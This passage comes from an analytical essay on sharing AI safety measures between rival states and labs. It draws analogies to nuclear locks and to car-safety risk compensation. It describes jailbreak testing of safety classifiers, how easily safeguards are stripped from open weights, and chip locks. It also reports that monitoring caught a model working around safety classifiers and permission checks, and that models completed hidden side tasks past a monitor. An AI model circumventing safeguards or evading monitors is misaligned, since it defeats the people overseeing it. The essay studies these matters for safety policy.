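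The partners therefore exchanged tasks, translations, settings and lessons about how tests go wrong. They used public benchmarks to avoid secret threat models, and published the results without naming the AI models tested. The lessons would also be useful to a Chinese laboratory, and would reveal nothing about British or American weaknesses. Some concern elicitation, but only basic steps such as checking that a low text limit isn't holding the model back. Even these partners hadn't settled what to share. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the network agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, but had yet to discuss what information its members should share.

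The United States and China have started more modestly, agreeing in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on very advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were to continue in Shenzhen. "Best practices" could mean little more than the advice from the third exercise, which is already public, or it could extend to elicitation.

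## External safeguards and the problem of removal

The early PAL was an add-on. The AI features most like it are classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, marks that identify content as AI-made, and proposed locks for AI chips. None of these changes the model's weights, so a sender can describe many of them, or even hand them over, without teaching the recipient to train a better model. But whoever controls a model can often remove the external safeguards its developer added.

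### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier sorts its inputs into categories, in this case harmful and harmless text. Building one starts with a document, called a constitution, that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals.

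A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes example requests and answers for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless queries so that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary users.

They train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

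Anthropic reports that in an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that the model refused. This increase matters because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifiers catch 95% of those, then out of a million requests they would stop nine or ten dangerous ones and about 3,800 harmless ones.

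People competing for prizes of up to $15,000 also spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field.

During the attacks on the prototype, an error in the surrounding software let testers see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. A recipient with a perfect copy of the classifier could make the same mistake, so even an external filter takes some know-how to install.

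### Later versions and the model's insides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. The second replaces the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of a conversation. The third screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute, then uses a better one to check whatever the first flags. The fourth uses a linear probe for the screening. The refusal rates come from ordinary customer traffic.

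| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most reliable of these results. The fourth version's security score is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, and the second version's on two weaknesses, so the ranking of the later versions could be due to chance. Expert attackers outside the main test also found universal jailbreaks for the third version.

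The probe is cheap because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the decision depends on

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

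The probe also makes the system harder to share because it works only with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rival would have to train its own probe from the published description. Anthropic made the classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, so sharing the classifier's weights would mean giving away a version of that model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest integrating the safeguards still more closely with the model, for example by letting the classifier's signals affect the model's choice of words. Engineers similarly began building nuclear locks into the weapon. The written constitution and the general method remain easy to share, but the most efficient version of the safeguard is becoming part of the model it protects.

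### Safeguards that developers have given away

OpenAI avoided giving away a private model by starting from models that were already public. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two classifiers made from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The classifiers take a developer's policy as input and reason about whether a text breaks it, so the developer can change the policy without retraining them.

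The weights reveal little about OpenAI's closed models, but the release did disclose some of how the company works. The classifiers build on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, according to TechInformed. *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, published by Maginative, reports that OpenAI had devoted up to 16% of its computing to safety reasoning in some recent launches. A rival could learn from this roughly how much OpenAI values such protection, but not how to build a better model.

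The larger classifier scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test of applying several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Maginative reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. OpenAI could therefore share the general tool while withholding the labelled examples that give the strongest protection.

Watermarks can be even more separable. In 2024, Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a method for watermarking language model output, together with its code. A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. In the simplest version of SynthID-Text, the software draws two candidates in this way. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1. The software then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

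If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If they are the same token, the probability is 0.5, as it is in text without a watermark. If the candidates differ half the time, watermarked text has an average score of (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for other text. Over 400 tokens, chance typically moves the average by about 0.025, so the watermark is easy to detect. Over 25 tokens, chance moves it by about 0.1, so a detector can't reliably identify the watermark.

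The software needs only the probabilities the model has already calculated, so the code doesn't reveal how the model calculates them. The owner has to protect the key, but a recipient can make its own key. The recipient can also leave the software out.

Images can carry both a watermark and a provenance record, which is information attached to the file about where it came from. Many companies use a common standard called C2PA for these records. OpenAI says a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while a record can hold more detail. In partnership with Google, OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA records. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, no major rival of Google had used SynthID before.

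This is a rare case of one leading AI company adopting a direct competitor's safety feature. Separability probably helped, but both companies also benefit when one type of watermark covers more of the images people see. Companies that want to deceive people, or don't care whether others do, can choose not to use the watermark. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's measures do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

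### Fable and Mythos

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In Fable 5.1, a probe flags traffic related to cybersecurity, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

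The safeguards intervened so consistently in cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials of a test based on the Firefox browser.

These safeguards also make a model less useful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Much of the gap is probably due to tasks that the safeguards redirected to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the same arrangement in June, says the safeguards intervene in under 5% of sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered an intervention when a journalist asked it. Anthropic has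 since made the filters more precise.

Anthropic can therefore remove its safeguards, and it sells the model both with and without them. Its customers can't remove them because they never hold the weights. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would have the full abilities of Mythos 5.1, limited only by the behaviour trained into the model.

The June release also showed how a developer could use the same technique to withhold capability from rivals. Anthropic had planned to give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. After an outcry, it decided to redirect them openly to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI.

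### Locks on chips

Some researchers have proposed locks for the chips that run AI models. In one type of lock, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence for a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, its owner has to get a new licence from whoever controls the licences. The chip can check a licence's digital signature without containing the secret needed to forge one. PALs likewise kept the code from the people guarding the weapon.

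The mathematics of digital signatures is public, so the idea is easy to share, but it is harder to put the lock where an owner with physical access to the chip can't bypass it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developing hardware checks could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which a state may not want to show a rival. They add that some proposed designs would not depend on the chip's details, and that inspectors could back up the locks with spot checks on shipments.

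The recipient may also distrust the lock. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A chip that openly included a foreign lock would give more reason for suspicion. The two sides could try to reduce that suspicion by developing the lock together and letting outsiders look for flaws, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools in general.

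### Kletz's distinction

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, thought his profession relied too much on adding protective equipment to dangerous plants. After an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, he argued that engineers should more often avoid the hazard, for example by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site or using a safer one. He called a 1978 article on the subject "What you don't have, can't leak". Alarms, relief valves and scrubbers are add-on safety. A plant that doesn't contain the chemical is inherently safer, because its safety doesn't depend on equipment that someone could switch off to save money.

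The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, illustrates his point. A pesticide plant leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The refrigeration unit for keeping the chemical cool and the flare for burning escaping gas were out of use, and the scrubber for neutralising the gas did not stop the leak. The chemical was an intermediate product that the company did not need to store in such quantities.

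Input and output classifiers are add-on safety. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are more integral to it, but they still mask an ability the model has. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to be hard to remove. In 2024 researchers published TAR, a training method that seemed to preserve an open model's safeguards against many kinds of tampering. Another group soon found that small changes to the tests could make the protection fail, and warned that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

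Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project, took an approach closer to Kletz's by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later training on the subject for more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards, and their other abilities didn't suffer noticeably. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and much larger models might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Developers still can't publish the weights of a highly capable model and be confident that its safeguards will last.

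### Does easier sharing mean weaker protection?

The nuclear cases suggest that safeguards that are easier to share tend to protect less. Early permissive action links (PALs) were easier to explain than later ones but gave less protection. Insensitive high explosive makes a warhead inherently safer but is among the hardest features to share. In AI, an external classifier is easier to share than a safeguard that depends on the model's internals, but whoever runs the model can switch the classifier off.

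Some safeguards are separable but still hard to remove. The concrete building around a nuclear reactor is extremely hard to remove. Filtering the training data is simple to explain, and its effects last comparatively well. The sender would share a list of topics it considers dangerous, and perhaps some skill in sorting data. Trained refusals are the opposite case, because RLHF conveys a good deal of capability but the refusals it produces are easy to remove from an open model.

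How hard a feature is to share depends on what it teaches the recipient, while how hard it is to remove depends on where it sits in the system and who controls that system. A feature deep inside a system tends to be both revealing and hard to remove, so the two difficulties often occur together, but a sender should check them separately.

It also matters who would want to remove the feature. The Soviet government had no reason to remove the locks from its own warheads, since they protected it from thieves and disobedient officers. A Chinese company is in a similar position if it runs a model on its own servers and adds a classifier, which only the company can remove, to keep terrorists from using the model.

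A recipient that doesn't want a safeguard won't install it, and making the safeguard more durable does little to change that. A government that wants an AI system to help it design weapons won't filter weapons research out of the training data, however well the filtering works. Durability matters most when a recipient installs a safeguard willingly and then loses control of the weights or gives them away. Chinese developers including Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models. The safeguards that are easiest to share are often the least useful to these developers, because a classifier on a company's own servers can't protect a copy running elsewhere.

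Even so, a recipient's unreliability is a weaker reason to withhold a separable safeguard than an entangled one. Suppose a classifier would spare the sender 60 units of harm if the recipient kept it on, and sharing it would do the sender 2 units of harm. If the recipient is 90% likely to keep it on, sharing spares the sender an expected 54 units. If the recipient is only 10% likely to do so, sharing spares an expected 6, which still exceeds the 2 units of harm. If the method were entangled and sharing it did 40 units of harm, the sender would have an expected net loss of 34 in the second case.

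### Misuse and the model's own aims

These safeguards mainly address misuse by people. Classifiers block requests for dangerous help, watermarks make it harder to pass off AI-made content as human, and a chip lock would stop an unauthorised owner from using the chip. They do much less to stop a model from pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A classifier that detects weapons recipes is not designed to catch a model slipping a hidden flaw into ordinary software.

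Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's additional safeguards target misuse by bad actors. It assesses the risk from the model's own behaviour separately. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Developers can also use external safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Sharma and colleagues think a constitution could cover such misbehaviour, and Anthropic already uses one model to monitor another. But unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI model can look for a way around its lock. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. Together with some related behaviour, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal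 of its own.

LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it, against a monitor based on Opus 4.8. External monitoring therefore gives some protection against a misaligned model, but a recipient whose monitor is much weaker than its main model should expect less protection. Sharing a better monitor would help, but a general model good enough to supervise a frontier system would itself be valuable to a rival.

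## Safety features that encourage wider or riskier use

A safety feature can pass all five tests for separability and still lead its owner to use a dangerous system more. A better lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but a government that trusts the lock may keep more warheads ready to fire. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk because an activity has become safer. The tests would not detect this because they measure what the recipient gets, not how the recipient behaves afterwards.

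### How much extra use cancels the benefit

The rule for sharing held *u*, the number of uses, fixed. If the feature lowers the chance of an accident per use from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the recipient responds by changing its number of uses from *u*₀ to *u*₁, then

gain to the sender = *H* × (*u*₀*p*₀ − *u*₁*p*₁)

The gain is positive only if *u*₁/*u*₀ is smaller than *p*₀/*p*₁. In the earlier example, the feature lowered *p* from 0.010 to 0.004, so the break-even ratio is 2.5. The recipient began with 10 uses and *H* was 1,000, so the initial expected harm was 100.

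| Uses after sharing | Expected harm | Gain to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 | 60 | 40 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 160 | −60 |

If the sender also loses 5 by sharing, sharing stops being worthwhile at just under 24 uses. The recipient may also move the system into more dangerous work. If there are 15 uses and each could now do twice as much harm, the expected harm is 120, so the sender ends up worse off even though use has risen by only half.

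The value of *u*₀ should be the number of uses the recipient would have made without the feature, which may differ from the number it makes today. Suppose the recipient would have expanded from 10 uses to 25 anyway. The expected harm would then be 250 without the feature and 100 with it, so sharing gains the sender 150. An observer who saw only that use rose from 10 to 25 after the feature arrived would wrongly conclude that the feature had achieved nothing.

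Road traffic shows how hard it is to tell whether safety measures led to wider use or use grew for other reasons. VTPI, a transport research institute, points out that safety programmes tend to reduce crashes per mile but do less to reduce crashes per person, because people drive more miles. Some of that extra driving may be a response to safer roads, but people also drive more for unrelated reasons.

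### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from Sam Peltzman, an American economist. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman thought engineers had overestimated how many lives these features could save because they assumed people would go on driving as before.

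In a 1975 paper he related published figures on road deaths to economic and other variables. He used the fitted equations to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and compared the predictions with the actual deaths. The result he put forward "most confidently" was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that the features did protect people inside cars, but that drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians and other people outside the car, which cancelled the benefit.

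Peltzman's predictions were the weak point of his study. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for changes over time and found them too unstable to predict anything. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been analyzed separately, including those of motorcyclists. Once Robertson corrected for this and removed some misleading variables, the model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

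Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, saw signs that safety regulation led to riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle Up or Slow Down?*, thought riskier driving offset enough of the safety benefit to matter, though they could not estimate the offset precisely.

Part of the difficulty is that people choose when to wear a belt. If drivers buckle up because a road is dangerous, belt use will be correlated with accidents even if it causes none. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the introduction of belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were not responses to danger. Their data covered all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Greater belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars.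 It had no statistically significant effect on deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would have suffered from more careless driving.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government's engineering estimate was 5,536. The government's estimate was therefore too high, as Peltzman had suspected of such estimates, but Cohen and Einav did not find that worse driving explained the gap.

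*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside cars. Most estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. A few did show an effect, mainly when populous states were given more weight, so the evidence doesn't rule out that some drivers compensated for wearing belts by driving less carefully.

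The break-even ratio helps to explain why seat belts reduced deaths overall. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence suggesting that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat occupants in an accident. Belt wearers would need to have 67% to 100% more accidents to cancel that benefit, and ordinary drivers have little to gain from driving that much worse.

Racing drivers who turn extra safety into speed can beat their rivals, so their position is closer than a commuter's to that of a state in an arms race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The study covers only one sport over a short period.

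### Locks and readiness

A state that worries about theft or unauthorised use can store its warheads in pieces, away from its missiles and aircraft. If it had permissive action links (PALs), it might decide that it no longer needed to do this and keep complete weapons with its forces at all times. That would give thieves more chances and leave leaders less time to correct a mistake. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who wrote about custody and launch procedures in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), is among those associated with this worry. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) treats readiness as something every nuclear state has to trade against other aims when it designs its controls.

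The usual reply is that a state would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. Soldiers would then be moving live warheads in a hurry, perhaps under attack. Locks would matter most at that point, even if they seem unnecessary while the weapons are in storage.

Which side is right depends on how much more dangerous a crisis is than an ordinary day. In a hypothetical case, a state without locks assembles its weapons for only 5 crisis days a year, but with locks it keeps them assembled all year. The locks halve the risk on any day, and the risk on an ordinary day with assembled, unlocked weapons is 1 unit.

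| Risk on a crisis day | Without locks, 5 days | With locks, 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 50 | (50 + 360) / 2 = 205 |
| 100 units | 500 | (500 + 360) / 2 = 430 |

The locks quadruple the risk in the first case and reduce it in the second. If the state kept its weapons disassembled on ordinary days even with locks, the locks would halve the risk in both cases.

The reply also depends on the locks still being closed during the crisis. Narang (2020) explains that PALs only delay the use of a weapon, and that a nuclear state's main choice is when to lift such controls. If leaders fear that an attack will cut them off from their forces, they may send out the codes early. The locks would then have encouraged a more dangerous posture in peacetime and provided little protection in the crisis they were meant for.

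A state that keeps weapons assembled because it trusts its PALs also exposes those weapons to more accidents, such as fires and falls, which PALs do not prevent. An environmental sensing device or insensitive explosive might solve this problem, but better PALs would not.

None of this shows that PALs raised readiness in the Soviet Union, whose nuclear controls were secret. But a country sharing PALs would have more reason to worry about raising readiness if the recipient kept its weapons disassembled than if it had already deployed them.

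### Models of a race

Since 2022, Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and others have built mathematical models of how competitors respond when a technology becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing to be the first to use a new technology successfully.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of every round it has a fixed chance of moving up one level. In each round it can wait or use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

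The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Here *e* is enmity, or how much each state would hate to lose. It lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is low (0.3), and one state starts the race at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25% chance of moving up per round. The leader's weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time and fails harmlessly 50% of the time, while its most powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time. The key variable is the chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster.

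If that chance is 22%, the least dangerous stable outcome is for both to wait. The laggard then has about a 43% chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version, and the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4%.

Now suppose both states learn a safety technique that cuts the chance of an attempt causing a disaster from 22% to 16%. Waiting is no longer stable, so both immediately use the most powerful version they have. The leader causes a disaster 16% of the time, and the laggard sometimes causes one if the leader's attempt fails, so the overall risk rises to about 17%. A second improvement that cut the chance per attempt to 8% would lower the overall risk to about 9%, which is still more than double the risk before any sharing.

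In this model, greater enmity between rivals never lowers the risk of disaster. But it does make shared safety knowledge more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already taking the risks that a safety improvement might otherwise tempt them to take. The safest recipient for a modest improvement may therefore be an enemy that is already rushing, and the most worrying may be a cautious competitor.

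*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers explore a related model. Competitors choose a point on a curve that shows the most performance they can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the whole curve. A company could then keep its performance the same and be safer, but it could instead use the improvement to increase performance and beat its rivals.

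A simple example with invented numbers shows when a safety breakthrough lowers risk and when companies offset it by building higher-performance systems. If a system's risk is 0.2% per unit of performance and competition pushes every company to accept a 10% risk, each company builds a system with a performance of 50. If a breakthrough then halves the risk per unit, each company moves to a performance of 100 and the risk stays at 10%. But if nobody can yet build a system with a performance above 70, they all stop at 70 and the risk falls to 7%.

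Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, calls such a limit the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, so almost any safety improvement makes them safer. Careful companies operate well below it and have room to speed up, so only large improvements are sure to make them safer.

The group also thinks that a safety improvement will rarely increase total risk. In its model, that happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Total risk rises more easily in Stafford and colleagues' model, partly because their states can choose among only a few versions of the technology, so a small change can make them switch from waiting to rushing. Real developers can usually adjust more gradually, so a safety improvement would more plausibly lose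 some of its benefit than increase total risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that share a risk of disaster. They found a similar tipping point, with low risk sustaining a perpetual race and high risk ruling one out. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain firms from racing, and a safety feature that removes the fear also removes that restraint.

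People may not weigh risk as precisely as the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a laboratory game about AI development and traced participants' unsafe choices to their position in the race. If real developers also cut corners mainly because they are behind, making the technology safer may increase their risk-taking less than the models predict.

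### Safer AI and wider release

Guest and colleagues apply this reasoning to alignment. They argue that even work aimed only at reducing risk has commercial value, because a developer that thinks a model is safer will be comfortable using it for more things.

They describe a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe systems, which nobody would release, and very safe ones, which do little harm. A system in the valley is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a release would earn the developer 50 and bring society as a whole 150, while a disaster would cost the developer 200 and society 5,000 (these numbers are also invented).

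| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result | Released? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −30 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | Yes | −350 |
| 2% | 46 | Yes | 50 |

A method that lowers a model's risk from 40% to 10% makes the model much safer, but it leaves society worse off if people start using a model that nobody used before. The break-even ratio doesn't allow for any safe increase in use here, because use starts at zero. This is true whether or not the method reveals anything about its inventor's own models.

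Developers may also overestimate how safe their models have become. A filter that blocks advice on one group of pathogens could lead a company to release a model that still gives advice on others. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft's failure to train its Bing chatbot better. Existing methods could probably have hidden the chatbot's worst behaviour, but they might not have worked on more capable models. The episode alerted people to the problem without doing much harm.

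Better safeguards seem to lead developers to release models more widely. The critic who debated RLHF with Christiano thought the method had made ChatGPT controllable enough to launch. Anthropic evidently sells Fable 5.1 to the public only because it has filters, since only vetted users can get the same weights with looser ones. Far fewer people would be using the model without them.

That case is less alarming than the valley suggests, because the filters give the extra users very little access to the new model's most dangerous abilities while leaving its ordinary ones widely available. But the filters do much less to limit the model's own unintended behaviour, which can cause trouble more often when more people use the model. PALs leave a similar gap when they encourage a state to keep its weapons assembled.

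Guest and colleagues still conclude that work on alignment is extremely valuable and that developers and governments can manage the side effects. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it if the safeguards prove weaker than expected. Governments could require a licence for risky releases, so that developers do not decide based on their own profit how much risk everyone else bears. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models the makers of general AI systems and the specialists who adapt them, finds that a weak standard for the specialists alone can backfire, while suitable standards for both groups can improve safety and performance together.

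The case for a net gain is strongest when something other than fear of accidents limits how much the recipient uses AI. A company short of chips or customers can't double its use just because it has a better filter, and a company that already releases every model as soon as it is ready can't become much less cautious. In both cases *p* falls and *u* hardly changes. A sender should hesitate more over a military that has kept AI out of its weapons because it doesn't trust the technology. A separable feature that made AI weapons somewhat more reliable could persuade that military to field them.

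## Ways to share methods that are not separable

If AI developers share a safety feature only when it is separable, as the argument's first premise holds, they will withhold much of RLHF, their best elicitation techniques and some of their interpretability findings. But they can often share part of a method, or only the results of using it, and give away much less than if they shared the whole method.

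### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance the most capable AI systems, help the rival catch up with the leader, expose sensitive information, or give a partner with bad intentions an opening to do harm. They look for these risks in four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing a rival | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
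|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the checks cover only what both sides already know | Inspectors may learn about chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | Little | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | A state may push standards that suit its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, though partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or backdoors |
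| Evaluations | Indirect, through benchmark-chasing | Elicitation techniques could help directly | Serious for cyberattack tests, slight for tests of bias | Joint testing may require privileged access to models |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, an inspector can try to confirm that. An evaluator who set out to discover what data the model had seen would learn much more than the inspector.

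The ranking reflects the judgement of 22 researchers, not measurements. It also depends on how much weight a state gives to each risk. A government worried mainly about exposure might rank verification lower, because it can reveal a good deal about chips and data centres. The researchers did not assess RLHF or interpretability as separate areas, and they mention RLHF only in passing, for example as a method with a capability externality. By the same criteria, know-how about RLHF would probably rate poorly on the risk of helping a rival catch up, while code for reading a model's activations would resemble shared infrastructure.

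Verification and protocols are also less like a nuclear lock than most of the methods discussed so far, because neither makes a model behave better by itself. But verification can make it more worthwhile to share a method that does. In the rule for sharing, a 50% chance that the recipient would drop a safety feature halved the sender's expected gain. A sender that could check whether the feature was still in use would have less reason to discount the gain. In a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check compliance with nuclear test limits.

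### Sharing part of a method

A sender can limit what it gives away in at least five ways.

| What the sender does | What passes | What stays hidden | What trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the principle and keeps the implementation | The idea, and the news that it works | Code, data and settings | Little, because the recipient can try the idea itself |
| Shares test results but not the tests | Which faults the recipient's model has | Tasks and elicitation techniques | The recipient has to believe the results |
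| Comments on the recipient's own plan | Whether the plan contains a dangerous mistake | The sender's own method | The recipient has to reveal its plan and believe the answer |
| Tests through a secure environment or a third party | A score, or a yes or no | The model from the tester, and the test from the model's owner | Both sides have to trust whoever built the environment or does the testing |
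| Waits until the method is widely known | Nothing new | Anything still secret | None |

The security of model weights is a good subject for a published principle. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights while each company kept its own security measures confidential. A standard might require that no single employee can copy a model's weights, and leave each company to decide how to ensure this. Two rival countries would both benefit if powerful models were harder for criminals to steal. But the standard would also make each country's weights harder for the other's spies to steal, so even this principle gives a rival something of value.

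Sharing only a method's principle is less useful when the method depends on tacit knowledge. A recipient that knew only the principle of RLHF would have to work out the many small decisions that make the training succeed, perhaps while its models were already in use.

A sender that wants to keep its tests secret can run them on a rival's model and report the results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with each other's public models in 2025. The rival learns what is wrong but has to find its own fix. It also has to trust the report, and a hostile sender might invent faults to slow it down or hide real ones in order to exploit them.

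Spot checks could reduce this problem. Before reporting, the tester could publish a digital fingerprint of each task and its result, which would reveal neither but would make any later change detectable. The recipient would then choose a few tasks at random, see them in full and repeat them. If the tester had falsified 20 of 200 results, and the recipient could recognise a false result whenever it repeated the task, checking 15 tasks would find at least one false result about 81% of the time, and the tester would have to reveal only those 15.

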